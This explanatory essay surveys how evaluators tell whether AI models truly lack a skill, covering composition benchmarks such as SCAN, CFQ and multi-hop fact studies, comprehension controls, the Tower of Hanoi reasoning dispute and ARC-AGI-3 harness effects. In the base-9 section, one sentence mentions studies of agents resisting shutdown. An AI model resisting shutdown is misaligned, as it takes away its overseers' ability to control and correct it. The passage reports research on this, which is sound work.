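Each of these baselines covers only the skills the evaluator thought to test. If the whole task also needs another skill, the model may fall short because it lacks that skill.

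One possible explanation is that a model measures and plans well but loses track of where it is in a long task. Everitt and colleagues report that text length doesn't explain the drop in measuring. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model could handle long text and still forget which blocks it needs to measure again.

Their other results are mixed. In one task, the model had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and then build them, while the environment randomly altered a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their plans about as well in this task as when building was the only task, so they seem able to keep track. GPT-4o was almost perfect when building was the only task but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan, so poor tracking remains a reasonable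 explanation for its result.

The method also assumes that the model can work out how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

*Composition Collapse* may similarly leave a needed skill untested. To put four events in order, a model needs to know their dates and be able to sort them, but the paper's filters check only the facts. Qwen3-8B failed 92.9% of these ordering questions after passing the filters. When asked instead which of four events had happened after a given date or event, it failed only 38.5%. The samples are tiny, at 14 and 13 items, but the difference suggests that sorting was itself hard for the model. Asking it to sort dates given in the prompt would test this directly.

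In the robotics paper *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the missing skill and trained it. They tested policies in simulation on pairs of familiar tasks. They supplied the correct order and the right moment to switch, so the policy did not have to plan or track its progress. It still completed both tasks in only 2.63% of trials.

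They found that the second task started from wherever the first had left the arm and the objects, whereas in training every task had started from a standard position. Returning the arm to that position between tasks raised success to 9.47%. When the team instead trained each single task from more varied and realistic starting positions, success rose to 18.16%, even though no demonstration showed two tasks in a row. Random variation in the starting positions raised success to only 4.21%.

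Testing each task from its standard position would have missed this. Anyone using a baseline built on such tests would have attributed the whole shortfall to composition, when much of it was capability misgeneralization in a single skill.

An evaluator can look for an untested skill in a language model by asking it the parts of a question one at a time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for questions with two to four hops. The model answers the sub-questions in order, and each new sub-question includes the model's own earlier answers. If the model reaches the right answer this way but fails the original question, it can use its component skills in sequence. The failure must then come from breaking the question down, keeping track of the pieces, or some other step that the procedure did for it.

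Describing a failure to combine skills as a missing "combining skill" is useful only if the evaluator can test that skill separately from the whole task. Sorting dates and starting from an awkward position can both be tested separately. It is hard to find a similar skill in Yavuz's questions. Once a model has got from the Eiffel Tower to France, it only has to name the capital of France, which Qwen3-1.7B could already do.

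## Why do models that know the parts fail to combine them?

Qwen3-1.7B failed some of Yavuz's two-step questions even though it could answer both halves of each. The reason is hard to find when a model was trained on internet text, because nobody knows which facts appeared together in its training data. Researchers who study composition failures therefore often train their own models to control which parts are in the training data and in which combinations.

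### Commands with "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The commands use only 13 words and follow fixed rules, so anyone who knows the words and the rules can translate all of them. Lake and Baroni tested many recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and held back different commands in each experiment:

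| Commands held back for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" experiment, the networks were trained many times on "jump" alone and on the other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "run twice", but they still couldn't translate "jump twice". They did far better with "turn left", probably because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The jump action appeared only as the whole answer to "jump".

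One network's internal activity suggests that it never grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Its activity for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same pattern, while the closest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. When Lake and Baroni added eight different combinations with "jump" to the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

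The test with longer commands might also have been unfair because a network's own output determines when its answer ends, and in training every answer had ended by the 22nd action. Lake and Baroni therefore ran a control condition in which they ignored any stop signal that came before the answer reached the correct length, and used the network's next choice of action instead. This raised the best network's score from 20.8% to 60.2%, but another network's only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so stopping too early was a large part of the problem for the first network and a small part for the second. Even with the correct length supplied, the best network's accuracy fell from about 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48.

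The test commands also differed from the training commands in more than length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase like "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so the training set contained no phrase of that form. About 80% of the test commands contained one. A network could fail those commands because they were long or because it had never combined "around" with "thrice".

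### Matching the parts

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, looked for a more systematic way to choose what to hold back from training. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, which a model has to translate into database queries. A program generated each question by combining rules from a set of 443, which are the parts in this dataset, and recorded which rules it used.

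For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each name, verb and question pattern is as common in the test as in training, but the combinations are new.

To do this with thousands of questions, Keysers and colleagues measured how much the training and test sets differ:

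divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1−α)

Here p is the share of the training set that a part or combination makes up, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all of them. The divergence is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. α is 0.5 for parts and 0.1 for combinations. With the lower value, the divergence depends mostly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. For example, suppose there are only two combinations, and one makes up 99% of the test set. If that combination never occurs in training, the divergence is 0.98. If it makes up just 1% of the training set, the divergence drops to 0.36.

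A program then divided the questions so that the parts diverged by at most 0.02 and the combinations by about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind most current language models, on about 96,000 questions. The networks scored 97 to 99% on a random split but averaged 15 to 19% on the splits with new combinations. The most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "female Spanish film producer".

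Unfamiliar parts can't explain such a large drop, and length doesn't explain much of it either. Across all the data splits, the divergence between training and test combinations accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22%. But the hard splits don't hold length fixed. Their training queries were on average 16 to 27% shorter than their test queries.

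*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) disputes this explanation and attributes the failure to a lack of variety in the training data. In COGS, one of the paper's datasets, a transformer translates sentences into logical formulas. During training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as the object of a sentence. The test uses them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned", and the transformer got none of these right.

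Moisio and colleagues then added a different kind of phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", to the training data as both subject and object. Accuracy on the original test rose to 32%, though it varied a lot between runs. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. They conclude that the model needs evidence that all these phrases belong to one category and can go in the same places. In a related experiment, adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds made no difference.

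It is debatable whether such a test is fair. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 definition under which a training set is clearly fair if it shows every operation applied to every kind of input that the test will use. They think this requirement is too strict, because people easily understand sentences with structures they have never seen. But people have heard many other sentences by then, and language models already trained on a lot of ordinary text have no trouble with the COGS phrases.

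### Where these tests stand now

Large language models could solve SCAN by 2022. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompt with eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of translating short commands. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and finally "walk twice". Specialized smaller models also achieve near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need either extra training data or drastic design changes that may not work elsewhere.

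Without such help, the longer SCAN commands are still difficult for fairly small models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to imitate correct answers. The models scored 79% and 81% on the hard CFQ splits but only 18% and 12% on the longer SCAN commands. Reinforcement learning raised the SCAN scores to between 18% and 23%.

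The best of these models included 98% of the required kinds of action in its SCAN answers and matched the correct pattern at 92.4% of positions, but only 23% of its answers were completely right. This gap is weaker evidence of a composition failure than it seems because, as with the robots in ATOM-Bench, the average score on the parts is too high a baseline. The shortest answers have 24 actions, and a model that got each action right 92.4% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all 24 right only 15% of the time.

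### Longer problems and new patterns

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tests length and compositional generalization separately, using a number puzzle called Countdown. The player must reach a target using each given number once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The paper reduces each solution to a pattern, such as A × B × C + D, and counts rearrangements as the same pattern. It defines length generalization as solving puzzles with more numbers than in training, and compositional generalization as using a pattern that was missing from training, in puzzles with no more numbers than before.

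After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, three Qwen2.5 models attempted each longer puzzle 32 times. They found a correct solution at least once for 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of puzzles with six.

To test whether models could combine parts they knew, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the shortest. Before this training, it could already write such expressions but rarely used them on puzzles that required them. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught it when to use them.

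Accuracy depended on how the operations were arranged, even among problems with the same count of numbers. When the smallest model divided one pair of numbers by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), it was correct 88% of the time. When it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D), it was correct only 61% of the time. For the largest model, the figures were 91% and 80%. In the harder pattern, the model has to commit to dividing before it has written the complicated expression it will divide by. The same order of difficulty appeared with five numbers, and Park and colleagues conclude that structure predicts difficulty better than length does.

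However, the two tests partly overlap. A solution with five numbers always has a pattern that no solution with fewer numbers can have, so the length test also requires new combinations. It comes closest to testing length alone when the pattern only repeats a familiar step, as in A + B + C + D + E.

### Facts that a model can recall but not chain

Measuring the compositionality gap doesn't explain it. Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause by training models on invented facts.

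For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's friend was born, and the model had to answer immediately, without first naming the friend. After training on the biographies and on questions about single facts, a small GPT-2 model correctly answered at least 97% of the single-fact questions but 1% of the two-hop questions. In a related test, a model about six times as large also scored 1%.

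The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, the exposed group. The others appeared only in ordinary biographies, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. They then trained the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group. With the best mixture of texts, it answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of that group, but only 1% about everyone else. Gaps in its knowledge don't explain this, because it answered 82% of single-fact questions about the unexposed people. If its errors were unrelated, it should have answered about 67% of the two-hop questions about them.

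In the other study, the result depended on whether the *second* fact had appeared in a combination. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts linking made-up symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but the combined training examples used only 95% of them. The table also shows results for a modified "looped" model.

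| First fact seen in combinations? | Second fact seen in combinations? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect on new pairs | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues then examined the standard model's layers. When the model answered a two-hop question, it had usually identified the linking symbol by the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. When it answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up facts that the model had seen only on their own. The model could recall those facts when asked about them directly, but it couldn't use them as the second step of a two-hop question.

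Two repairs support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, one fact at a time, supplying them as internal activity instead of symbols and including no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially. The other repair, the looped model, passes its activity through the same four layers twice, so those layers can perform both lookups. Looping also helped with ordinary-language questions, although accuracy in the two hardest conditions was lower there, at 79% and 66%.

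### Writing out the step in between

If a model writes down the friend's name before answering, it can then read the name, and the second half of the question becomes an ordinary question about a single fact. A model that gets 97% of single facts right should get about 94% of such two-step questions right, if its errors are unrelated. This figure is a prediction, because Karmim and colleagues tested only immediate answers. If it held, it would show that the failure on immediate answers lies in passing the intermediate result between internal stages, since the facts and the order of the steps would be the same in both cases.

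A model that can chain facts in writing may not be able to do so silently. When Karmim and colleagues added only text that named the friend, the model got 2% of two-hop questions right, even for exposed people. Text that left out the friend's name raised this to 54%.

A prompt can also supply part of the solution, as the SCAN prompt does by showing the model how to split up a command. To test whether the model can split commands without this help, an evaluator could let it write out its working but give it no examples of splitting. If it then fails, the problem is probably planning.

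Some models fail to combine skills even when they write out every step. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recall facts it learned in training and to read new facts supplied with the question. A combined question requires both skills. For example, the supplied text might say who edits a newspaper, while the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is.

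The model got some combined questions wrong both before and after later training. In its attempts at these questions before that training, 86% of its first errors involved the supplied facts, and these errors came, on average, less than a fifth of the way through the chain. Yet a model trained only to read supplied facts got 98.5% of questions of a familiar kind right. Reading seems to work on its own but break down in the combined task, which is capability misgeneralization in a component. Writing down the intermediate result doesn't help if the model has already misread the first fact.

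### Learning the parts first

The later training was reinforcement learning on about 12,800 combined questions, and its effect depended on what the model had learned before. Cheng and colleagues compared two starting points, using chains of two to five facts:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Familiar chains | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation never practised |
|---|---|---|---|
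| Both component skills, separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The model that had learned both components separately nearly doubled its scores in all three columns after reinforcement learning. Models that had learned only one component gained much less. Other models had practised just enough combined questions to start at about the same level as the first model, and they hardly improved.

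Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had only made the model more likely to produce answers it could already find. They gave each model up to 512 attempts per question. The model first trained on the components stayed well ahead of its version from before reinforcement learning throughout, which suggests that it had learned something new. When they had first trained a model on combined questions instead, its version from before reinforcement learning caught up within 32 attempts. Even the successful model learned to combine the components from combined questions, so knowing the components was necessary but not enough.

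*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with chains of functions that transform a string of letters. After learning from worked solutions to three-step chains, the model solved 4.8% of new four-step chains. Adding reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step chains instead raised it to 42.6%.

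Another experiment left eight of the 24 functions out of the reinforcement learning. Adding these functions back individually barely improved accuracy on longer chains, but adding chains that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. So the model had to practise using the functions together.

Cheng and colleagues got better results when the training before reinforcement learning taught the components separately, while Kong and colleagues got better results when it used worked chains. The difference may come from the tasks, since Cheng and colleagues' components draw on two different sources of information and Kong and colleagues' string functions don't. Both teams agree that this earlier training has to cover the components. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of it, accuracy on new three-step chains after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%.

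### Is combining itself a skill?

If combining is a skill, a model that knows the parts but can't combine them still lacks a skill. Results from Kong and colleagues fit this view quite well. The researchers distinguish functions from routing, which determines where each intermediate result goes next. One routing rule might send only the first result to the third step, while another sends both the first and the second. When they left one routing rule out of reinforcement learning, the model did worse on chains that needed it, and practice on shorter chains with that rule largely restored its performance. Routing can therefore be missing like any other component, and a developer can teach and test it.

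The GPT-2 model trained only on separate facts also seems to have had this kind of deficit. It failed two-hop questions about everyone, including the people whose facts it had learned best.

The standard model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a strong counterexample. It chained new pairs of facts perfectly as long as both facts had appeared in other combinations, so it already had the skill of chaining. The researchers then repaired many of its failures without showing it another combined example. In SCAN, too, the networks could apply "twice" to "run" and translate "jump" alone, but couldn't apply "twice" to "jump". The failures in both experiments are generalization failures. Treating combining as one more component also risks a regress, because the model would have to combine that component with the rest, and one could call that yet another skill.

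Some models may lack the skill of combining parts, while others may have it but fail to generalize it. An evaluator can start by checking whether the model ever combines familiar parts successfully. If it never does, it probably lacks the skill. If it combines some parts but not others, a generalization failure is more likely, unless it has memorized the successful combinations.

In Karmim and colleagues' study, the model may have memorized the answers it got right about the exposed people, because the added text may have included those same combinations. They suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of chaining facts. One could check by teaching the model that an exposed person has a new friend, also from the exposed group, and then asking for the birthday of that person's friend. The model should give the new friend's birthday if it chains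 the facts, and the old friend's if it memorized the combination.

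## Did the model misread the task, or did the test get in its way?

A model can fail a test despite having the skill the evaluator wants to measure, either because it didn't understand the instructions or because the format stopped it from answering. Evaluators use control conditions to check for both causes. They check understanding by asking an easier question in the same setting. They check the format by keeping the problem the same and changing how the model receives it or gives its answer. Either change can reveal an auxiliary task demand of the kind Hu and Frank studied.

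### Adding in base 9

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The digits run only from 0 to 8, so 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10. That leaves a 0 in the right-hand column and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so it leaves a 0 and carries 1. This is ordinary school addition, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used sums like this to find out whether language models had a general method for addition or one that worked only in base 10. They tested GPT-4 and three other models in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They chose these bases partly to keep the difficulty similar, so that a drop in accuracy would point to unfamiliarity rather than harder arithmetic.

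A model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9 has added in base 10. It may be unable to add in base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction. To find out which, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check that gives the model the same description of base 9 but asks only for the next whole number after a given one. After 38 comes 40, whereas a model still working in base 10 would answer 39. The check also has to include numbers like 37, which is followed by 38 in both bases, to detect a model that carries every time. If the model gets both kinds right, it has understood the rule, and its failure on the addition needs another explanation.

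They wrote such a check for each of their 11 tasks. Each check is much simpler than its task, but its answer under the changed rule still differs from its answer under the usual one.

| Changed rule | Task | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0 | Run or write a program | Pick an item from a short list |
| English sentences have a different word order | Find the main subject and verb | Put a simple sentence back into normal order |
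| Knights and bishops swap starting squares | Judge whether a four-move chess opening is legal | Say where the knights and bishops start |
| One or two guitar strings have a different tuning | Give the finger positions for a chord | Name the first three notes on each string |
| The picture must come out rotated or flipped | Write code that draws an object | Also draw a line at the top, which should move with the picture |

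On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied at least partly on procedures that don't transfer. A model that adds well in base 10 and passes the check but fails in base 9 has failed to generalize. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9 until they had practised.

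The checks can require the same skill as the test. Naming the number after 38 in base 9 takes a carry, so a model that fails may have misunderstood base 9 or may be unable to carry in it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on intuition to decide what counts as a simpler task.

The placement of the check also affects what a pass shows. For some tasks, the check came in a separate prompt. A pass then shows that the model can understand the rule from its description, but the model could still have ignored the same description when it did the sum. For other tasks, such as drawing, the check and the task shared a prompt. A pass then shows that the model understood the rule in the prompt where it had to use it, but the easy question may remind the model of the rule. Running the check both ways would show whether the reminder helps. Researchers who test whether agents resist being shut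 down use a related control, clarifying the instructions to see whether the resistance goes away.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Some tests have no unusual rule for a model to miss. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, asked language models a question in plain English: Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. In general, the answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

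They wrote four variations, none obviously harder than the others:

| Variation | Brothers | Sisters | Mentioned first | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Brothers | 2 |

GPT-4 attempted each variation 60 times. It was right nearly every time on variation 4 and almost never on variation 3. The same pattern appeared whether the prompt encouraged it to think carefully or told it to output only the number. Other leading models, including Claude 3 Opus, also scored low on average, and their scores varied widely between variations.

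The question is arguably ambiguous, since it assumes that all the siblings share the same parents. Every variation has that ambiguity, so it can't explain why a model passes one and fails another.

A model might also fail because it struggles with families, or with the arithmetic, or because it hasn't registered that Alice is a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues wrote three easier control problems to test these explanations. Each keeps the form of the original and changes the final question. They adjusted the family sizes so that the correct answers matched the original ones, which means that a tendency to output certain numbers can't account for a difference. These are the controls for variation 1:

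| Control question | Family | Answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 3 brothers, 4 sisters | 7 | Add the two numbers |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 7 brothers, 3 sisters | 7 | See that the sisters share their brothers |
| How many girls are there in total? | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 | Recognize that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters |

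The models did well on the controls. The question about girls is the most informative because it uses the same family as the original and the same sum, 6 + 1. A model that gets it right has read the sentence, recognized that Alice is a girl and added correctly.

The remaining step is to look at the family from the brother's side and count Alice among his sisters. None of the controls tests that step separately, though a question such as "Alice has a brother called Bob. Does Bob have a sister?" might. GPT-4 could probably take the step at least some of the time, since variation 4 requires it too. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that the working behind the correct answers was mostly sound. They describe the reasoning as fragile, not absent, which fits the results better than a simple lack of ability would.

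They attribute the swings to changes irrelevant to the problem, but the study doesn't isolate which change caused them. Variation 3 differs from variation 4 in the numbers, in the order of the two facts, and in whether Alice has one brother or one sister. A further control could keep the numbers from variation 4 and put the sisters first.

Repeating the question and taking the most common answer would not have helped on the variations the models mostly failed, because their answers clustered on wrong numbers.

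The team's 2026 journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, includes reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini. These did clearly better, but their scores still fluctuated between variations of the same problem. Both models are about two years old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. A leading model of late 2026 would very likely solve the Alice's brother problem, but its success would not be very informative, because the problem has been online since 2024 and newer models have probably trained on it. A fair test would need new problems of the same kind.

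Models still misread tasks, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but a comprehension check could test it.

### Did the reasoning collapse, or was the answer too long?

If a length limit cuts off a three-digit answer, the evaluator can raise the limit and try again. It is harder to know what to do when producing a long answer is part of what the test measures. This problem was the subject of a noisy dispute in 2025.

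*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be raised in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The last column below assumes that a model uses about ten tokens to write each move.

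| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked that each one was legal and that the disks ended up in the right place. The solution did not have to be the shortest. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Accuracy also fell to zero on the other three puzzles, though the size at which this happened depended on the puzzle.

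Two further results made this look like a failure of reasoning. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models collapsed, the models began to write less working, even though they were well below the limit on output length. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, but this made no real difference.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that credits the model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said it started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that the long puzzles ran into output limits. Some models responded to these limits by stopping partway and writing that the pattern continued and they wouldn't list the rest. The simulator scored these answers as failures.

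The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs must cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong people. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, but there is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that size, so even a perfect solver's score would have "collapsed" to zero.

This second point is correct, and it removes the largest River Crossing puzzles from the evidence, but it doesn't explain the failures on the smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could reliably produce the 31 moves for five disks in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the internet, so the model may have had little practice with it.

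The objection about output limits is right for 15 disks but doubtful for eight. By the estimate in the table, a list of 255 moves takes up about 4% of the available tokens, which leaves plenty of room for working out the solution. Apple replied that the errors begin long before any limit could matter. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and a limit that cuts answers short can't explain an illegal move that early.

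The position of the first error also suggests that single moves became less reliable in the bigger puzzle, and that the models didn't fail just because a longer list gave them more chances to slip. A model that makes one mistake in every 40 moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would complete the 31 moves for five disks 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so almost every time. This is only a rough calculation, but if single moves did become less reliable, the failure would be a capability misgeneralization.

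The early errors don't completely rule out the format as a cause, however. A model that expects to write hundreds of moves may work carelessly from the start, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once when it had a whole tower to build. It could then make an error at move 40 because the answer is long, even if the answer is never cut off. The decline in reasoning near the collapse is consistent with this explanation.

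### A program instead of 32,767 moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. On the face of it, this is an ideal control condition, because the puzzle is the same but the models no longer have to write out the long list of moves.

But the program is much easier to write than the list. To move n disks to the third peg, it moves the top n − 1 to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. It uses the same rule to move each smaller stack and takes a few lines. It is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it without working anything out.

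Writing the program and carrying it out are different skills. Someone who understands the puzzle perfectly would probably still make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 handwritten moves, and that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason. Someone else might follow the rule flawlessly for hours without being able to explain it. Apple's control, which gave the models the method in the prompt, also supports this distinction. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, supplying it should have helped, but it didn't.

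Lawsen's result therefore shows that the models had learned how to solve the puzzle, or at least a program that solves it. This weakens the claim that they couldn't reason about the puzzle, but not the narrower claim that they couldn't follow a simple procedure for long without losing their place. Following a long procedure is also a skill, and it matters when a model has to work through a long checklist without running code.

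An evaluator could test whether a model understands the program or only remembers it by changing the puzzle so that the textbook answer no longer works. For instance, the disks could start scattered over all three pegs. A model that understands the rule should be able to adapt it.

### One move at a time

Researchers can also avoid the long answer by asking for it in pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had models work on the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and also had two models work on it in conversation. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. The team concluded that output limits explained only part of the original failure.

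When the team tested only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a crossing that large needs a boat for at least four, and with such a boat the models can repeat one short routine. Even so, a large part of the reported collapse on River Crossing was a test artefact, while most of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi apparently was not.

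In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had their model make each move through a tool and then see the new position, so it never had to remember where the disks were. Even so, its performance collapsed no later than before.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) later described a system that used a small, cheap model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call asked the model for one move and gave it the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The system made several calls for each move, threw out answers that were badly formatted or suspiciously long, and chose among the rest by vote.

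Shojaee and colleagues gave the model the method but left it to keep track of the disks. Su and colleagues tracked the disks but let the model choose the moves. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method and tracked the disks, and they also used voting to catch occasional errors. The three teams used different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the models seem to have had trouble following a strategy while keeping track of the disks over many moves, not with any single move.

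The small model made single moves very reliably, but the software around it stored the position, and the software's designers chose the rule. It would therefore be odd to say that the model can solve the puzzle with 20 disks.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

How much the surrounding software should do is now an open question for one of the main tests of unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

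The score depends on both success and the number of actions, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. A low score can therefore come from slow learning as well as from failure.

To play the games, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each new grid, passes on its actions and controls what it sees of the past. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded attempts, prompted OpenAI to look into why its models did so badly on the games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness.

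That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The headline result combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

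ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model decides which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" harness uses the memory features that a company has built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, at several levels of reasoning effort:

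| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the model solved nearly everything at every level of effort, so it could evidently work out the rules of unfamiliar games. This is good evidence that it scored lower on the standard harness because it lacked access to its own earlier work, which extra reasoning only partly made up for.

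In the bottom two rows, oddly, the model did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that reasons in private loses that reasoning after each move, while one that doesn't writes more in its visible notes. ARC Prize doesn't say, and one run at each setting is too few to tell. With no reasoning, there should have been little to save, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, which suggests that saved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. A fuller record of the game may account for most of that gain.

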